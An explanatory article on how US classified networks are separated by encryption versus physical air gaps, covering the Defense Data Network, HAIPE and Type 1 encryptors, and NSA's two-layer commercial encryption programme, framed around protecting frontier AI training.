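# Encrypted classified networks and physical air gaps: what each protects, and which suits frontier AI training

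## How classified and unclassified networks are kept apart

The United States government runs separate computer networks for information of different sensitivity. The best-known classified networks are SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network), which carries material up to Secret, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System), which carries Top Secret material and compartmented intelligence that only specially cleared people may see. Both work much like the public internet. Computers break data into packets, and routers forward each packet using the address in its header.

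Writers on security often call these networks air-gapped, which strictly means that no wired or wireless network path connects them to anything outside. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 2)* (2023), for instance, discusses SIPRNet and JWICS under that title. The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019), a leaked page from the intelligence agencies' internal encyclopedia, describes classified networks as "typically" air-gapped from the internet and from less classified networks. It adds, however, that some people use the term to mean no connections at all, while others mean only no connection to the internet.

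SIPRNet is broadly air-gapped from the internet in the loose sense of the term. It has its own terminals and routers, and no router forwards packets directly between it and the internet. Data that has to move between classification levels goes through a controlled transfer point. SIPRNet is not air-gapped in the strict sense, because messages leaving a base may travel over long-distance lines that are leased from a telephone company or shared with unclassified traffic. On those lines, encryption keeps the Secret packets separate. AI laboratories face the same choice between encryption and physical separation when deciding how to guard their most capable models.

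### Three kinds of separation

Physically separated networks use different cables, switches and computers. An air gap is complete physical separation, with no outside path. The cost rises with distance because each network needs its own lines across a country or an ocean.

Cryptographic separation lets several networks use the same lines. A device encrypts one network's traffic before it enters the shared lines, and a matching device decrypts it at the far end. An eavesdropper on those lines can collect every packet but cannot read the contents without the key.

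Software-enforced separation relies on the network equipment to deliver each packet only where the rules allow. The Defense Communications Agency's *Defense Data Network Subscriber Security Guide* (1983) describes an example from the Defense Data Network (DDN), the US military's packet network of the 1980s. The DDN's design allowed for up to 16 "routing communities" of subscribers. The switch where a message entered the network marked it with the sender's communities. The switch at the other end checked the mark against a table and delivered the message only if the recipient belonged to one of those communities.

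According to the same guide, a packet might reach the wrong subscriber because of faults in a switch's software or hardware, addressing errors by the sending computer, or deliberate attacks on the lines between switches. If software alone separates the communities, that subscriber can read the data. Adding encryption between the communities prevents this because the subscriber doesn't have the key.

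### One message between two Secret sites

Suppose an analyst at a Secret workstation sends a file to a colleague at a distant base. The file crosses the local network to a router at the edge of the analyst's own base. According to *DISN* (Shannon 2008), a briefing by the then head of the data division at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the local network and its "premise router" belong to the military command on the base, and the long-haul backbone belongs to DISA. So far the file has stayed on the red side, where data travels in readable form and anyone with access to the cable could copy it.

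The packet next reaches the encryptor, a box with one red port and one black port. The military's standard type is the High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE). A typical modern encryptor takes in the whole packet, including the address of the colleague's computer, through the red port. It encrypts the packet and places the result inside a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the other base, a method called tunneling. The new packet leaves through the black port and crosses the carrier's line, where routers read only the outer address. The distant encryptor removes the outer packet, decrypts the original and sends it through its own red port to the colleague's network.

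Installers also keep the two sides physically apart, because a cable carrying readable data can leak a faint copy of its signal into a nearby one. OODA Loop's *And you wonder* quotes John Schoonover, who worked on a large Defense Department network deployment, as saying the required distance is six feet.

In practice, a message may pass through more stages. Shannon's plan for 2009 gave Secret and unclassified traffic separate edge routers, and its diagram shows encryptors alongside the Secret ones. This suggests some messages are decrypted at a Secret hub before a second encryptor sends them on. Each such hub would be another red location that needs guards and locks.

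Encryption does not protect the red side, which depends on buildings, clearances and local controls, all of which can lapse. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) checked whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had corrected problems that earlier audits had found in the physical and logical safeguards at SIPRNet access points.

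### The lines underneath

SIPRNet is better understood as a service that runs over the Defense Information Systems Network (DISN), the Pentagon's worldwide transport network, than as a set of cables. DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* reproduces the official definition of the DISN, which covers "DoD-owned and -leased telecommunications and computing subsystems, networks, and capabilities". The guide lists SIPRNet and JWICS as DISN data services in the same row as NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, which connects to the internet.

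Shannon's briefing shows how much this arrangement depends on encryptors. In May 2008 DISA was moving both NIPRNet and SIPRNet onto a new DISN core. The move of NIPRNet, the unclassified network, was nearly finished. The move of SIPRNet, the Secret network, was due at the end of the month, "pending receipt of encryption devices", and ten of the remaining European transitions were waiting for them. SIPRNet's core was also due to support a newer version of the internet's addressing system two years after NIPRNet's, and the listed obstacle was developing encryptors that could handle it.

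JWICS uses similar components. The defence reporter Courtney Albon wrote in December 2022 that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which manages the network, designed it in the 1990s for secure video conferences, and that it had more than 200,000 users. The agency's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, told reporters that its networks had traditionally run over "physical fiber lines, undersea cables". Edwards (2022), in *Doug Cossa on DIA's Modernization Plan for Top-Secret Network*, reported that Cossa described the hardware due for replacement as routers, switches and encryption devices, which are also standard in commercial networks.

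These documents show that classified networks use partly leased transport, but not what percentage is commercial or whose fibre carries a particular Secret circuit. The official definition of DISN includes leased transport but gives no proportion. In 2008, one of Shannon's stated objectives for both networks was to "minimize dependencies on commercial leased bandwidth", so such dependencies existed then, but he gave no figure. DISA's guide also lists commercial satellite services among those DISN offers, without specifying which classified traffic uses them.

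### Keys

A key is a secret number that controls how an encryption method scrambles data. Designers usually assume that an opponent knows the method, or will eventually learn it, so the protection depends on the key.

In shared-key encryption, both ends hold the same key, *K*. The sender encrypts the message *M* as *C* = *E*(*K*, *M*) and transmits *C*, and the recipient recovers *M* = *D*(*K*, *C*). This is fast enough for heavy traffic. The hard part is getting *K* to both ends without anyone else seeing it, and on military networks trained people do this as an ongoing job. Bentley's *Cyber Security Red Tails* describes an Air Force communications squadron that issues keys to customers on other bases so they can use SIPRNet in the field.

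The number of keys can also grow quickly, because a network of *n* encryptors needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys if every pair has its own. The DDN's planners expected to need up to 500 encryptors for Secret users, which would have required as many as 124,750 keys. Giving a whole group one key avoids this, but a single captured device may then expose the whole group's traffic.

In public-key encryption, each device keeps a private key and publishes a related public key. Two devices that have never shared a secret can use these keys to agree on a new shared key over an open line, then encrypt the bulk of their traffic with it. A device can also sign a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Devices still need a way to confirm that a public key belongs to the device that claims it. Networks generally use certificates for this, which are statements of ownership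 signed by an authority that every device already trusts.

### The Defense Data Network debate

In the early 1980s, it was unsettled whether encryption alone should separate classified from unclassified traffic. The DDN's 1982 programme plan proposed a single backbone for all users. Encryptors on the trunk lines would protect traffic between switches, and a second layer of encryption between subscribers would divide the shared network into logical subnetworks. All of the encryption would use the KG-84, a military-grade device.

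The Deputy Under Secretary of Defense responsible for communications and intelligence asked for a review of other options. One was to encrypt unclassified data with the commercial-grade Data Encryption Standard (DES). Another was to split the network physically into classified and unclassified parts, with some way to share capacity in a crisis. A working group from the Defense Communications Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three contractors spent the summer of 1982 comparing the options on performance, cost, technical risk, schedule and security risk.

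They chose a mixture, in which the DDN would have two backbone segments, each with its own switches and trunks, joined at several points by "gates". Classified traffic could pass through a gate, cross the unclassified segment in encrypted form and return through another gate, but traffic that began in the unclassified segment could never cross the classified one. Each gate would add a layer of KG-84 encryption to the traffic it let out. It would sit in a facility cleared for Secret material and run fixed software that no control centre could change remotely.

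Inside the classified segment, encryption still separated Secret users from Top Secret and intelligence users. Every classified subscriber connected through an Internet Private Line Interface (IPLI), a functional predecessor of today's network encryptors. The side of the IPLI that handled unencrypted data checked each packet's destination against a table of permitted addresses and rejected any packet whose destination wasn't listed. It encrypted the contents and passed the other side an index number for the destination. The other side checked the index and supplied an address that the backbone could use. For arriving packets, it also checked that the sender was in its table. The planners estimated that the network would need 970 IPLIs at its largest probable size.

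The guide set no security requirements for cables and modems, because "unconstrained access to such media must be assumed." The devices that kept the networks apart, IPLIs and gates, had to meet the highest of its four trust levels, which required a security model and six person-months of attempted break-ins. Switches in the classified segment needed two person-months of such testing, and those in the unclassified segment had no special requirement. Some circuit boards for the switches came from Hong Kong, while the encryption equipment had to follow NSA construction practices.

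This concentration of trust is both the main attraction of cryptographic separation and its main risk, because a flaw in the encryptor defeats the separation. The planners seem to have wanted a safeguard against this. They intended to start with several physically separate networks and merge them in stages as the devices became available. After joining the Top Secret and Secret networks, they planned to remain able to split them again quickly "if security concerns ever dictate". A later device called BLACKER, expected around 1987, would let trusted computers communicate across security levels.

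In November 1983 a Defense Communications Agency guide described the two-segment architecture as "now being implemented". The guide is good evidence of what the planners chose and had started to build, but it cannot show how many of the later mergers took place. It also omits the working group's scores for the rejected options, so the reasons for preferring a partial split to the original single backbone have to be inferred from the design.

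### What an attacker may want

An attacker who gains access to a shared line may want to read, alter or interrupt the traffic, and encryption protects against some of these better than others.

Encryption most directly prevents an attacker from reading traffic. To read it from the black side, an attacker needs the key, a flaw in the device or a weakness in the encryption method, and otherwise has to find a way onto the red side. The timing and volume of packets can still reveal information when their contents are encrypted, which is why the DDN's planners listed encryption of the trunk lines under "traffic flow security".

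An attacker can sometimes alter encrypted traffic without being able to read it. Some encryption methods combine each bit of the message with a bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order could change the amount without learning the key. An ordinary checksum does not reliably stop this, because it uses no secret and the attacker may be able to adjust it to match. Modern encryptors add an authentication code, a short value computed with a key, and discard any packet whose code is wrong.

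An attacker can interrupt an encrypted network without breaking its encryption, by cutting a cable, jamming a satellite link or flooding a router. The remedy is spare capacity. Edwards reported that Cossa's plan for JWICS included backup lines and automatic routing around failures. A system confined to a single building does not depend on long-distance lines, but it cannot serve users at other sites.

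## The case for government-certified encryptors

Supporters argue that if the encryptor is sound, the line doesn't have to be trusted. A hostile intelligence service that owned every cable and router between Secret networks at two bases could delay, drop and count packets, but it couldn't read them or alter them undetected. On this view, money and guards should go to the encryptor and the unencrypted network behind it, because guarding the fibre adds little secrecy.

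An agency that built its own private transatlantic cable would still need to encrypt everything on it, because nobody can watch a cable along its whole route across an ocean. The planners of the Defense Data Network assumed in 1983 that outsiders could reach the wires. Once the traffic is encrypted, the main benefit of exclusive ownership is reliability.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for classified systems across the US government, applied this reasoning in 2007. Its *National Policy Governing the Use of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE)* describes agencies that were starting to use "commercial and foreign public" internet infrastructure for sensitive traffic. CNSS responded by requiring better encryptors. Older link encryptors protect a single circuit, with one device at each end. They work badly on a packet network because every router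 along the way has to read the address, so each hop would need to decrypt the packet and encrypt it again. With a network encryptor, routers need only the outer address, so they can forward the packet without decrypting it. CNSS therefore told agencies to replace link encryptors step by step, and to buy only HAIPE-compliant devices for this work after September 2008.

### The rules for untrusted lines

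The main current statement of the view is CJCSI 6211.02E, an instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued on 3 August 2026. Under it, all wide-area transport counts as untrusted, whether the military or a commercial carrier runs it, and encrypted tunnels (cryptographic encapsulation) protect the traffic.

The 2012 version's requirements depended more on who ran the line and where it was. STIG Viewer's *DSAWG approval must be obtained before tunneling classified traffic outside the components* (2024) reprints a Pentagon configuration rule based on that version. A military command needed approval from DSAWG, a departmental security working group, before tunneling classified data beyond its own local network over either an unclassified network outside the DISN or the DISN's unclassified lines outside the continental United States. A violation counted as high severity.

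The approval rule takes into account who owns the line, which doesn't affect the strength of the encryption, so the rule makes more sense as a check on the command that sets up the tunnel. Even with a strong cipher, a careless configuration at one base can give an intruder a way into a network that many other commands share.

The choice of equipment is narrow, whatever the line. The Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021) requires the department's components to use NSA-approved products to protect classified communications. The NSA sets the standards, evaluates the products, rules on exceptions and acts as the central buyer. Because the same agency assesses every encryptor on the network, a mistake in its assessment can affect the whole network.

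Senior officers also see an operational drawback in keeping networks physically apart. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs DISA and commands the organisation that defends the Pentagon's networks, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* (2026) that the military was moving beyond "isolated hardware-defined networks for each coalition". He said building a mission network from scratch can take months. DISA's alternative is a single Secret network from which commanders can assemble what they need using standard parts. He expected the first working version of the coalition network, which will carry information up to Secret, by January 2027.

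On security, he argues that defenders can protect one standard environment better than many different ones. DISA had already moved more than 40,000 users and 300 sites of the Pentagon's support agencies onto a common network. It was also using commercial technology in important regions to reroute traffic automatically when a line failed, which is much easier when an organisation can use whatever lines are available.

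Stanton's testimony only partly supports the case for certified encryptors. It is good evidence that the Pentagon finds separate hardware slow and hard to defend, but it doesn't show that encryption alone is enough to replace it. Stanton never mentioned encryptors. The merged network he wants would separate partners using "zero trust", in which software continually checks each user and device before granting access to particular data. The networks he wants to merge also mostly carry information at the same level, Secret, and merging them is a smaller step than letting Secret and public traffic share a cable.

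### What Type 1 certification covers

Type 1 is the NSA's label for equipment it has certified to protect classified information. The label applies to products, not to keys or algorithms on their own, according to *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?* (2021), an explainer from Curtiss-Wright, which sells encryption hardware. The glossary entry *nsa approved product* from NIST, the US standards agency, specifies that the equipment protects information "when appropriately keyed". Even a certified device can't protect information if its key is stolen, so the protection also depends on distributing keys securely, a problem that certification doesn't solve.

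The NSA has not published its full test requirements, but the general areas they cover are well known. Each area addresses a different way that a device with a strong cipher can still leak.

**Algorithms.** Curtiss-Wright describes two families of algorithms in Type 1 products, one classified and one public. This mix is long-standing policy. In a fact sheet on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the public cipher that also protects most web traffic, CNSS (2003) encouraged agencies to use both NSA-developed and public algorithms. CNSS accepted AES for classified information, with longer keys for Top Secret, but only in products the NSA had reviewed. Anyone can obtain AES, so the benefit of certification is confidence in how a particular device implements it.

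**Red and black circuits.** Inside the device, designers keep the circuits that handle readable data (red) apart from those that handle encrypted data (black). Ideally, data would pass between them only through the encryption engine, but a few items have to bypass it, such as a marking that tells routers to give a packet priority. Each bypass is a possible leak, because faulty or malicious software on the red side could hide data in it. Designers therefore keep these paths narrow and check what crosses them.

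The leakage that makes installers keep red and black cables apart can also happen inside an encryptor. The encryptor's black cable leaves the building, so any trace of the red signal on it reaches the untrusted line. The government calls work on these emanations TEMPEST. Under its general TEMPEST programme, the NSA certified commercial equipment after the manufacturer showed that the equipment met a 1992 national laboratory standard.

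A common tamper-response design keeps an encryptor's keys in memory that needs constant power. When a sensor detects that the case has been opened, the device cuts that power and erases the keys, so a thief who opens it doesn't get them.

A broken encryptor can be more dangerous than a missing one. When a cipher combines the message *P* with a secret stream *S*, the encrypted message is *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*, where ⊕ flips each bit of *P* if the matching bit of *S* is 1. If a fault makes *S* all zeros, then *C* = *P*, and the device transmits the message in readable form while all its indicator lights look normal. To prevent this, a designer can run two encryption engines side by side and shut the black port, which carries the encrypted output, when their results disagree.

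**Custody.** Many Type 1 devices are "controlled cryptographic items". Such a device is unclassified when it holds no keys, but its holders must still record where it is and who has it, and the NSA audits those records. The Department of Defense also requires its component organizations to train the people who use and repair this equipment and to have plans for destroying it in an emergency.

These rules are a burden where an enemy might obtain the equipment, and the government has created a category with fewer of them. CNSS describes the Cryptographic High Value Product as an encryptor that uses public algorithms and needs less administrative control. According to the manufacturer General Dynamics Mission Systems' page *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption*, these devices can still follow the HAIPE specification but protect information only up to Secret.

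The HAIPE specification covers much less than NSA certification. It is meant to make encryptors from different manufacturers work together, and CNSS stated in 2007 that it contained no requirements for implementation, environment or performance. Two encryptors can therefore exchange packets correctly while one of them leaks information through its power cable. The NSA has to certify the security of each device separately, along with every software upgrade to a certified device. This should catch some harmful updates, but it may also delay urgent fixes.

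### One packet through a HAIPE

The government has not published the full HAIPE specification, but HAIPE builds on IPsec, a set of public standards for encrypting internet packets, so its main steps are probably close to the public ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describes IPsec's overall design in RFC 4301. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005, RFC 4303) defines the format of the encrypted packet.

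Suppose a workstation at one Secret base sends a 1,400-byte packet to a server at another.

**Policy lookup.** The packet enters the near encryptor through its red port. The encryptor compares the packet's addresses, and possibly other details such as the type of traffic, with an ordered list of rules. Under IPsec, the matching rule tells it to encrypt the packet, let it through unencrypted, or discard it. If no rule matches, the encryptor discards the packet. On a classified boundary, an administrator's overly broad "let it through" rule could expose the whole network even if the encryption has no fault.

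The near encryptor must determine which device protects the server. In ordinary IPsec, an administrator often enters this by hand, while version 3 of the HAIPE specification lets encryptors find one another automatically on large networks. The two devices then prove their identities to each other, for instance by signing part of their exchange with private keys. RFC 4301 also requires a table of what each authenticated device may do, which stops the encryptor at one base from claiming traffic meant for another.

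**Agreeing on a key.** In the usual public method, called Diffie–Hellman, both devices know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. One chooses a secret *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*. The other chooses a secret *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*, from which they derive their encryption keys. If *p* is large enough, an eavesdropper with ordinary computers has no known practical way to calculate this shared result from the two transmitted numbers. Without the authentication step, an attacker between the devices could run the exchange separately with each one and read everything.

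HAIPE also supports pre-placed keys, which people load into the devices beforehand. These are useful for multicast, where one sender transmits to a whole group at once, because every member can hold the same key. A central HAIPE can also send keys to other HAIPEs over connections that are already secure, a feature that CNSS still listed as a future enhancement in 2007.

The result is a security association. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe this as a kind of IPsec connection, made up of all the settings both sides need to agree on, including the algorithms, key lengths and traffic to protect. The encryptors reuse it for later packets, so they don't repeat the authentication and key agreement for most packets.

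**Encryption and the integrity tag.** CNSS's 2007 policy describes a HAIPE mode based on AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which encrypts a packet and protects it from alteration in one process. The encryptor divides the packet into 16-byte blocks *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. It chooses a value *N* that it has never used before with the key *K*, and computes

*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ *E*(*K*, *N* ‖ *i* + 1),

where *E* is AES and ‖ means joining two values together. It then computes a 16-byte tag

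*T* = GHASH(*H*, *A*, *C*) ⊕ *E*(*K*, *N* ‖ 1).

The function GHASH mixes the encrypted data *C* with a few unencrypted header fields *A*, using a secret value *H* that the encryptor derives from *K*. Changing any bit of *C* or *A* almost certainly changes the correct tag. An attacker who guesses a tag at random has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right.

This method fails if an encryptor uses the same *N* twice with one key. The two streams of secret bits are then identical and cancel out, so that *C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′, and an eavesdropper who knows one message can read the other. For this reason the public standard for using GCM with IPsec requires automatic key management. HAIPE's pre-placed group keys must need some other safeguard, which the 2007 policy doesn't describe, since several senders may share one key and a device may restart while using it.

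When the encryptor wraps the result in an outer packet with a new header, it adds a number identifying the security association and a sequence number that increases by one with each packet. HAIPE can copy some traffic-handling fields from the inner header to the outer one, which helps routers but gives an observer a little information.

The replay check catches valid packets that an attacker has recorded and sent again later, which still carry a correct tag. The receiving encryptor keeps a sliding window of recent sequence numbers, at least 32 and preferably 64 packets wide in the public standard. It rejects any packet whose number it has already accepted or is too old to fall within the window. It then checks the tag and marks the number as received only if the tag is correct. If it marked the number before checking the tag, an attacker could send a forged packet with a very high number,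 which would push the window forward and cause the encryptor to reject genuine traffic.

The far encryptor decrypts the original packet and checks its addresses against the rules for this security association. Even a packet from an authenticated encryptor fails this check if it carries a source address that the encryptor isn't authorized to use. If the packet passes, the encryptor sends it through the red port to the server.

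HAIPE differs from ordinary IPsec most clearly in its additions for large military networks, which include automatic discovery, group keys and a standard way to manage encryptors over the network. Version 3 devices work with encryptors that follow the older 1.3.5 specification, so an organisation can upgrade one site at a time. CNSS expected manufacturers to build version 3 into individual computers and terminals as well as the boxes at a site's edge. Building it into a computer or terminal would shrink the red side to that one machine.

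The public standard, IPsec, is still changing. It has long allowed encryption without an integrity check, which leaves altered packets undetected. IETF's *EESP* (2026), a draft of a modernised packet format, would allow only algorithms that combine the two, as GCM does.

### The cost in bytes

Every packet grows on its way through the encryptor. With IPsec, AES-GCM and the older and still common version of internet addressing (IPv4), a 1,400-byte packet gains 56 bytes:

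| Addition | Bytes |
|---|---|
| New outer header | 20 |
| Security association number and sequence number | 8 |
| The part of *N* that travels with the packet | 8 |
| Padding to a multiple of four bytes | 2 |
| Padding length and type of contents | 2 |
| Integrity tag | 16 |
| **Total** | **56** |

Encryption adds 56 bytes to a packet, which is 4% of a 1,400-byte packet but 88% of a 64-byte one. This overhead is minor for large file transfers but can be substantial for phone calls. A compressed call might send 50 packets of about 64 bytes every second, so encryption would raise its data rate from about 25.6 to 48 kilobits per second. The increase matters when many callers share a satellite link.

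Encryption also makes full-sized packets too large for ordinary Ethernet networks, which carry packets of up to 1,500 bytes. In this example, a 1,500-byte packet would become 1,556 bytes after encryption. Either the sender has to limit packets to 1,446 bytes or a device has to split the larger ones, which adds work and can cause failures that are hard to diagnose.

The 56-byte figure is a reasonable estimate from the public standards, not a measurement of any HAIPE device, so HAIPE's actual overhead may differ. CNSS listed several ways version 3 reduced overhead, including more compact packet formats, and expected a later feature to compress the inner header before encryption. Whether encryptors can keep up with AI training traffic is a separate question that depends on their speed.

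### Outside the encryptor's protection

An encryptor protects the confidentiality and integrity of packet contents between one red port and another. It authenticates the other encryptor, but it can't detect a cleared employee stealing files or an intruder using that employee's password. It will carry the stolen data to another red site like any other traffic.

An encryptor separates a Secret network from the outside world but joins all the Secret sites to one another, so an attacker who breaks into the least secure base can try to reach the others through the tunnel. The encryptor won't stop malicious software sent this way, because every packet will arrive with a valid authentication tag. Supporters of certified encryptors generally accept this and rely on other measures, such as clearances and monitoring. Critics who want no outside connection regard it as the main weakness, because an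 isolated system has no distant site that an attacker could come through.

An encryptor also does not hide the fact that two sites are communicating. The IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, RFC 4303, includes optional padding and dummy traffic but notes that they work only under certain conditions, such as enough traffic between the encryptors to hide individual flows. The Department of Defense treats detection, traffic analysis and jamming as threats in their own right and addresses them partly through a separate set of measures called "transmission security". It is therefore unfair to fault an encryptor for failing to conceal or maintain a link, but its buyer still has to deal with those problems in some other way.

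### Secret evidence

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind a Type 1 certificate. In *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023), Curtiss-Wright told its customers that much of the information about Type 1 was classified and that it could discuss only the public part, though it had an interest in explaining the product well. A leaked NSA classification guide makes it Secret even to link certain public algorithms with a certified product, and Top Secret to compile a list that matches algorithms to equipment.

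Defenders of the system regard this secrecy as a strength. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may know of attacks that no university has discovered. It can test devices against those attacks only if the results stay secret, because a published report would reveal both the attack and any remaining weakness. An opponent who doesn't know which algorithm a device uses also has to do more work before trying to find the key.

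Critics reply that secrecy limits the number of people who can find mistakes. Thousands of researchers have tried to break AES, whereas only a small group can examine a classified design, and many of them work for the organisation that approved it. A buyer can't tell a thorough evaluation from a hurried one, since both produce the same certificate. Critics also point out that the NSA's intelligence mission could give it a reason to leave a weakness in place. That worry is less persuasive for equipment that guards America's own secrets, because an adversary who found the weakness could use it against the US.

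The Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting telephone calls, offers some support to both sides. The NSA designed and classified its cipher, Skipjack. In 1993 five outside cryptographers, including Stephen Kent, who later wrote RFC 4303, examined the cipher at the government's invitation and found no significant weakness. Their judgement held up reasonably well after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Researchers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher.

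The rest of the system did worse. Clipper attached a field to each conversation so that the government could recover the key, and protected that field with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a card that used the same scheme. He realised that a user could try random fields until one passed the check, because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The flaw let users evade government access but did not expose their messages. Still, an outsider found it soon after getting the equipment, and custody rules for Type 1 devices prevent that kind of scrutiny.

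An AI laboratory would have to take much of this on trust. According to Curtiss-Wright, Type 1 devices are available to the US government, its contractors and certain other organisations with federal sponsorship. A laboratory outside these groups probably couldn't buy one. An eligible laboratory would receive a certified device and custody rules, but probably not the test results.

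## The case for two layers of commercial encryption

Agencies can also protect classified traffic without Type 1 equipment. Under the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme, an agency buys two approved commercial encryptors and places one behind the other, so that everything is encrypted twice. The NSA founded the programme on the principle that "properly configured, layered solutions can provide adequate protection of classified data". The requirement for two independent layers is often called the Rule of Two.

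One layer of AES, correctly built and configured, already keeps an eavesdropper out. The second layer guards against an administrator's mistake, a faulty update or a flaw that an attacker finds before the manufacturer does. Because an attacker who gets through one layer finds only data that is still encrypted, supporters don't need to claim that a commercial encryptor is as trustworthy as a Type 1 device.

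The programme's other attraction is speed. The NSA promises that an agency can field a system "in months, not years", because it starts from a published design and products already on sale. Commercial encryptors are not subject to the custody rules for controlled cryptographic items, so an agency can buy, ship and replace them much like other network equipment. The agency still has to guard the room, because classified data enters one of the two encryptors unencrypted.

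### Capability packages

The NSA publishes its designs as "capability packages", with separate packages for links between sites, Wi-Fi on a campus, mobile devices, stored data and portable battlefield networks. Each package specifies how to arrange the equipment but doesn't name products, which the customer chooses from an NSA list. To get a product onto that list, a manufacturer has a laboratory test it under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and signs an agreement with the NSA.

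A product stays listed for two to three years before the NSA moves it to an archive, according to Dunker and Green's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, an undated NSA briefing. This pushes manufacturers to have newer versions tested, but it also means that an agency that installs a pair of encryptors has to keep track of whether they are still listed.

The package for linking sites competes most directly with HAIPE encryptors. The NSA approved version 1.0, then called the Multi-Site Virtual Private Network package, in 2012. The current version is the Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package 1.3.0, dated 27 March 2026. According to NSA's *Capability Packages*, it joins networks "operating at the same security level", which includes classification, compartments and limits on distribution. A Secret site can therefore use it to reach another Secret site across the internet, but not to pass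 files to an unclassified network.

### Two tunnels and three zones

Suppose the workstation at one Secret base again sends a 1,400-byte packet, *M*, to a server at another. The packet crosses the red network to the inner encryptor, which encrypts it with a key *K*₁:

*C*₁ = *E*(*K*₁, *M*).

The inner encryptor passes *C*₁ into a short stretch of network known as the gray zone, where all user traffic has one layer of encryption. The outer encryptor then adds its own layer, with a different key:

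*C*₂ = *E*(*K*₂, *C*₁).

Only *C*₂ enters the black network, which may be the public internet. At the far base, the outer encryptor removes its layer and passes *C*₁ to the inner encryptor, which recovers *M*. The outer encryptor never holds *K*₁, so an attacker who seizes it can see the inner encryptors' addresses and the amount of traffic but can't read the file. The inner encryptor has no direct connection to the internet.

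Each tunnel can use IPsec, the public standard on which HAIPE is based, or MACsec, which encrypts the frames that carry packets over an Ethernet link. Dunker and Green allow two layers of IPsec or one layer each of IPsec and MACsec. A site that uses the public internet also needs a firewall outside the outer encryptor.

Double encryption uses more of the line's capacity. With the packet format from the previous section, each layer of IPsec adds 56 bytes to a 1,400-byte packet, so the packet leaves the base at 1,512 bytes. That is too large for ordinary Ethernet, though it would have fit with one layer. With two layers, the sender has to keep its packets to 1,390 bytes or some device will split them. A 64-byte packet from a phone call grows to 176 bytes, which raises the call's data rate from 25.6 to about 70 kilobits per second, compared with 48 for a single layer. These figures are estimates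 from the public standards, and a MACsec layer would add less.

### Keeping the layers apart

If the two encryptors ran the same software, an attacker could use one flaw against both, so the NSA requires diverse components. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, integrators originally had to buy the two layers from separate manufacturers, but the NSA now also permits some solutions from a single manufacturer. This makes sense if that manufacturer's two products have separate origins, since products from different companies can also share code. However, it makes the rule harder for outsiders to check, because confirming that one company's products are independent requires access to their source code, while different company names are visible on the boxes.

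Staff also manage the two encryptors separately, the outer one from computers in the gray zone and the inner one from computers on the red side, so a stolen password for one shouldn't open the other. Each layer has its own certificate authority.

The NSA's "Enterprise Gray" annex, written for large organisations, lets a central office manage gray equipment at many sites and lets several kinds of CSfC network share that equipment. The NSA says sharing reduces costs, and it probably does. But an intruder in the central office could reach the outer layer at every site the office manages, and the organisation would then depend on its inner encryptors.

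The gray zone is also a good place to detect an intruder. Almost everything there should be encrypted traffic between a few known devices, along with some management traffic. An unfamiliar address or a readable web request suggests that one of the encryptors has failed or that someone has broken in. On an ordinary office network, these signs would be much harder to spot among thousands of legitimate connections. A separate NSA annex sets out what agencies must monitor and how often they must review the results.

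Some other packages separate the layers less. According to the NSA, both layers of encryption in the mobile design end on the user's device. A flaw in that phone or laptop may then expose the data even if both layers work, because the device holds the data in readable form. The NSA has drafted guidance on devices that separate the layers in hardware, which suggests it regards the shared device as a weakness. The 2026 package for stored data also added a design that uses disk-encryption software for both layers.

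### Who accepts the risk

An agency has to register its system with the NSA. In the process that Dunker and Green describe, the agency meets the programme office, then submits its design for the office to check. If the design departs from the package, a review board and a technical council examine the difference before a senior official decides whether to allow it. The NSA warns customers that deviations found late can take a lot of time, so an agency with unusual needs may not get its system within months. Registrations also expire, and the agency has to renew them.

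The official formally responsible for the agency's system signs the registration. According to NSA's *Solution Registration*, this official either asserts that the system follows the package or acknowledges that the NSA has approved the departures from it, and in both cases accepts the risk of using the system. With CSfC, unlike Type 1, the NSA approves only the general design and the list of parts, and the agency is responsible for assembling and maintaining them correctly.

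Each package comes with a classified assessment of its remaining risks, which the NSA makes available to government customers through SIPRNet and JWICS. An AI laboratory could download the multi-site package, buy listed products and copy the design without federal sponsorship, which makes CSfC far easier to adopt than Type 1 equipment. But without government access, the laboratory couldn't read the NSA's assessment of the design's weaknesses.

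### Changes in version 1.3.0

The previous version of the multi-site package, 1.2.0, dates from March 2023. Dunker and Green give a target of 18 to 24 months for revisions, so the new version took considerably longer. Both versions use the same basic design of two nested tunnels.

NSA's *Capability Package Annex Schedule* listed three planned changes. Two would expand the requirements for administrators' desktop computers and the rules for MACsec Key Agreement, the protocol by which MACsec devices obtain their keys. The third would make tunnel mode a "threshold" requirement, NSA's term for something a system must do now, as opposed to an "objective" it should work towards. The alternative, transport mode, leaves the original packet's header readable.

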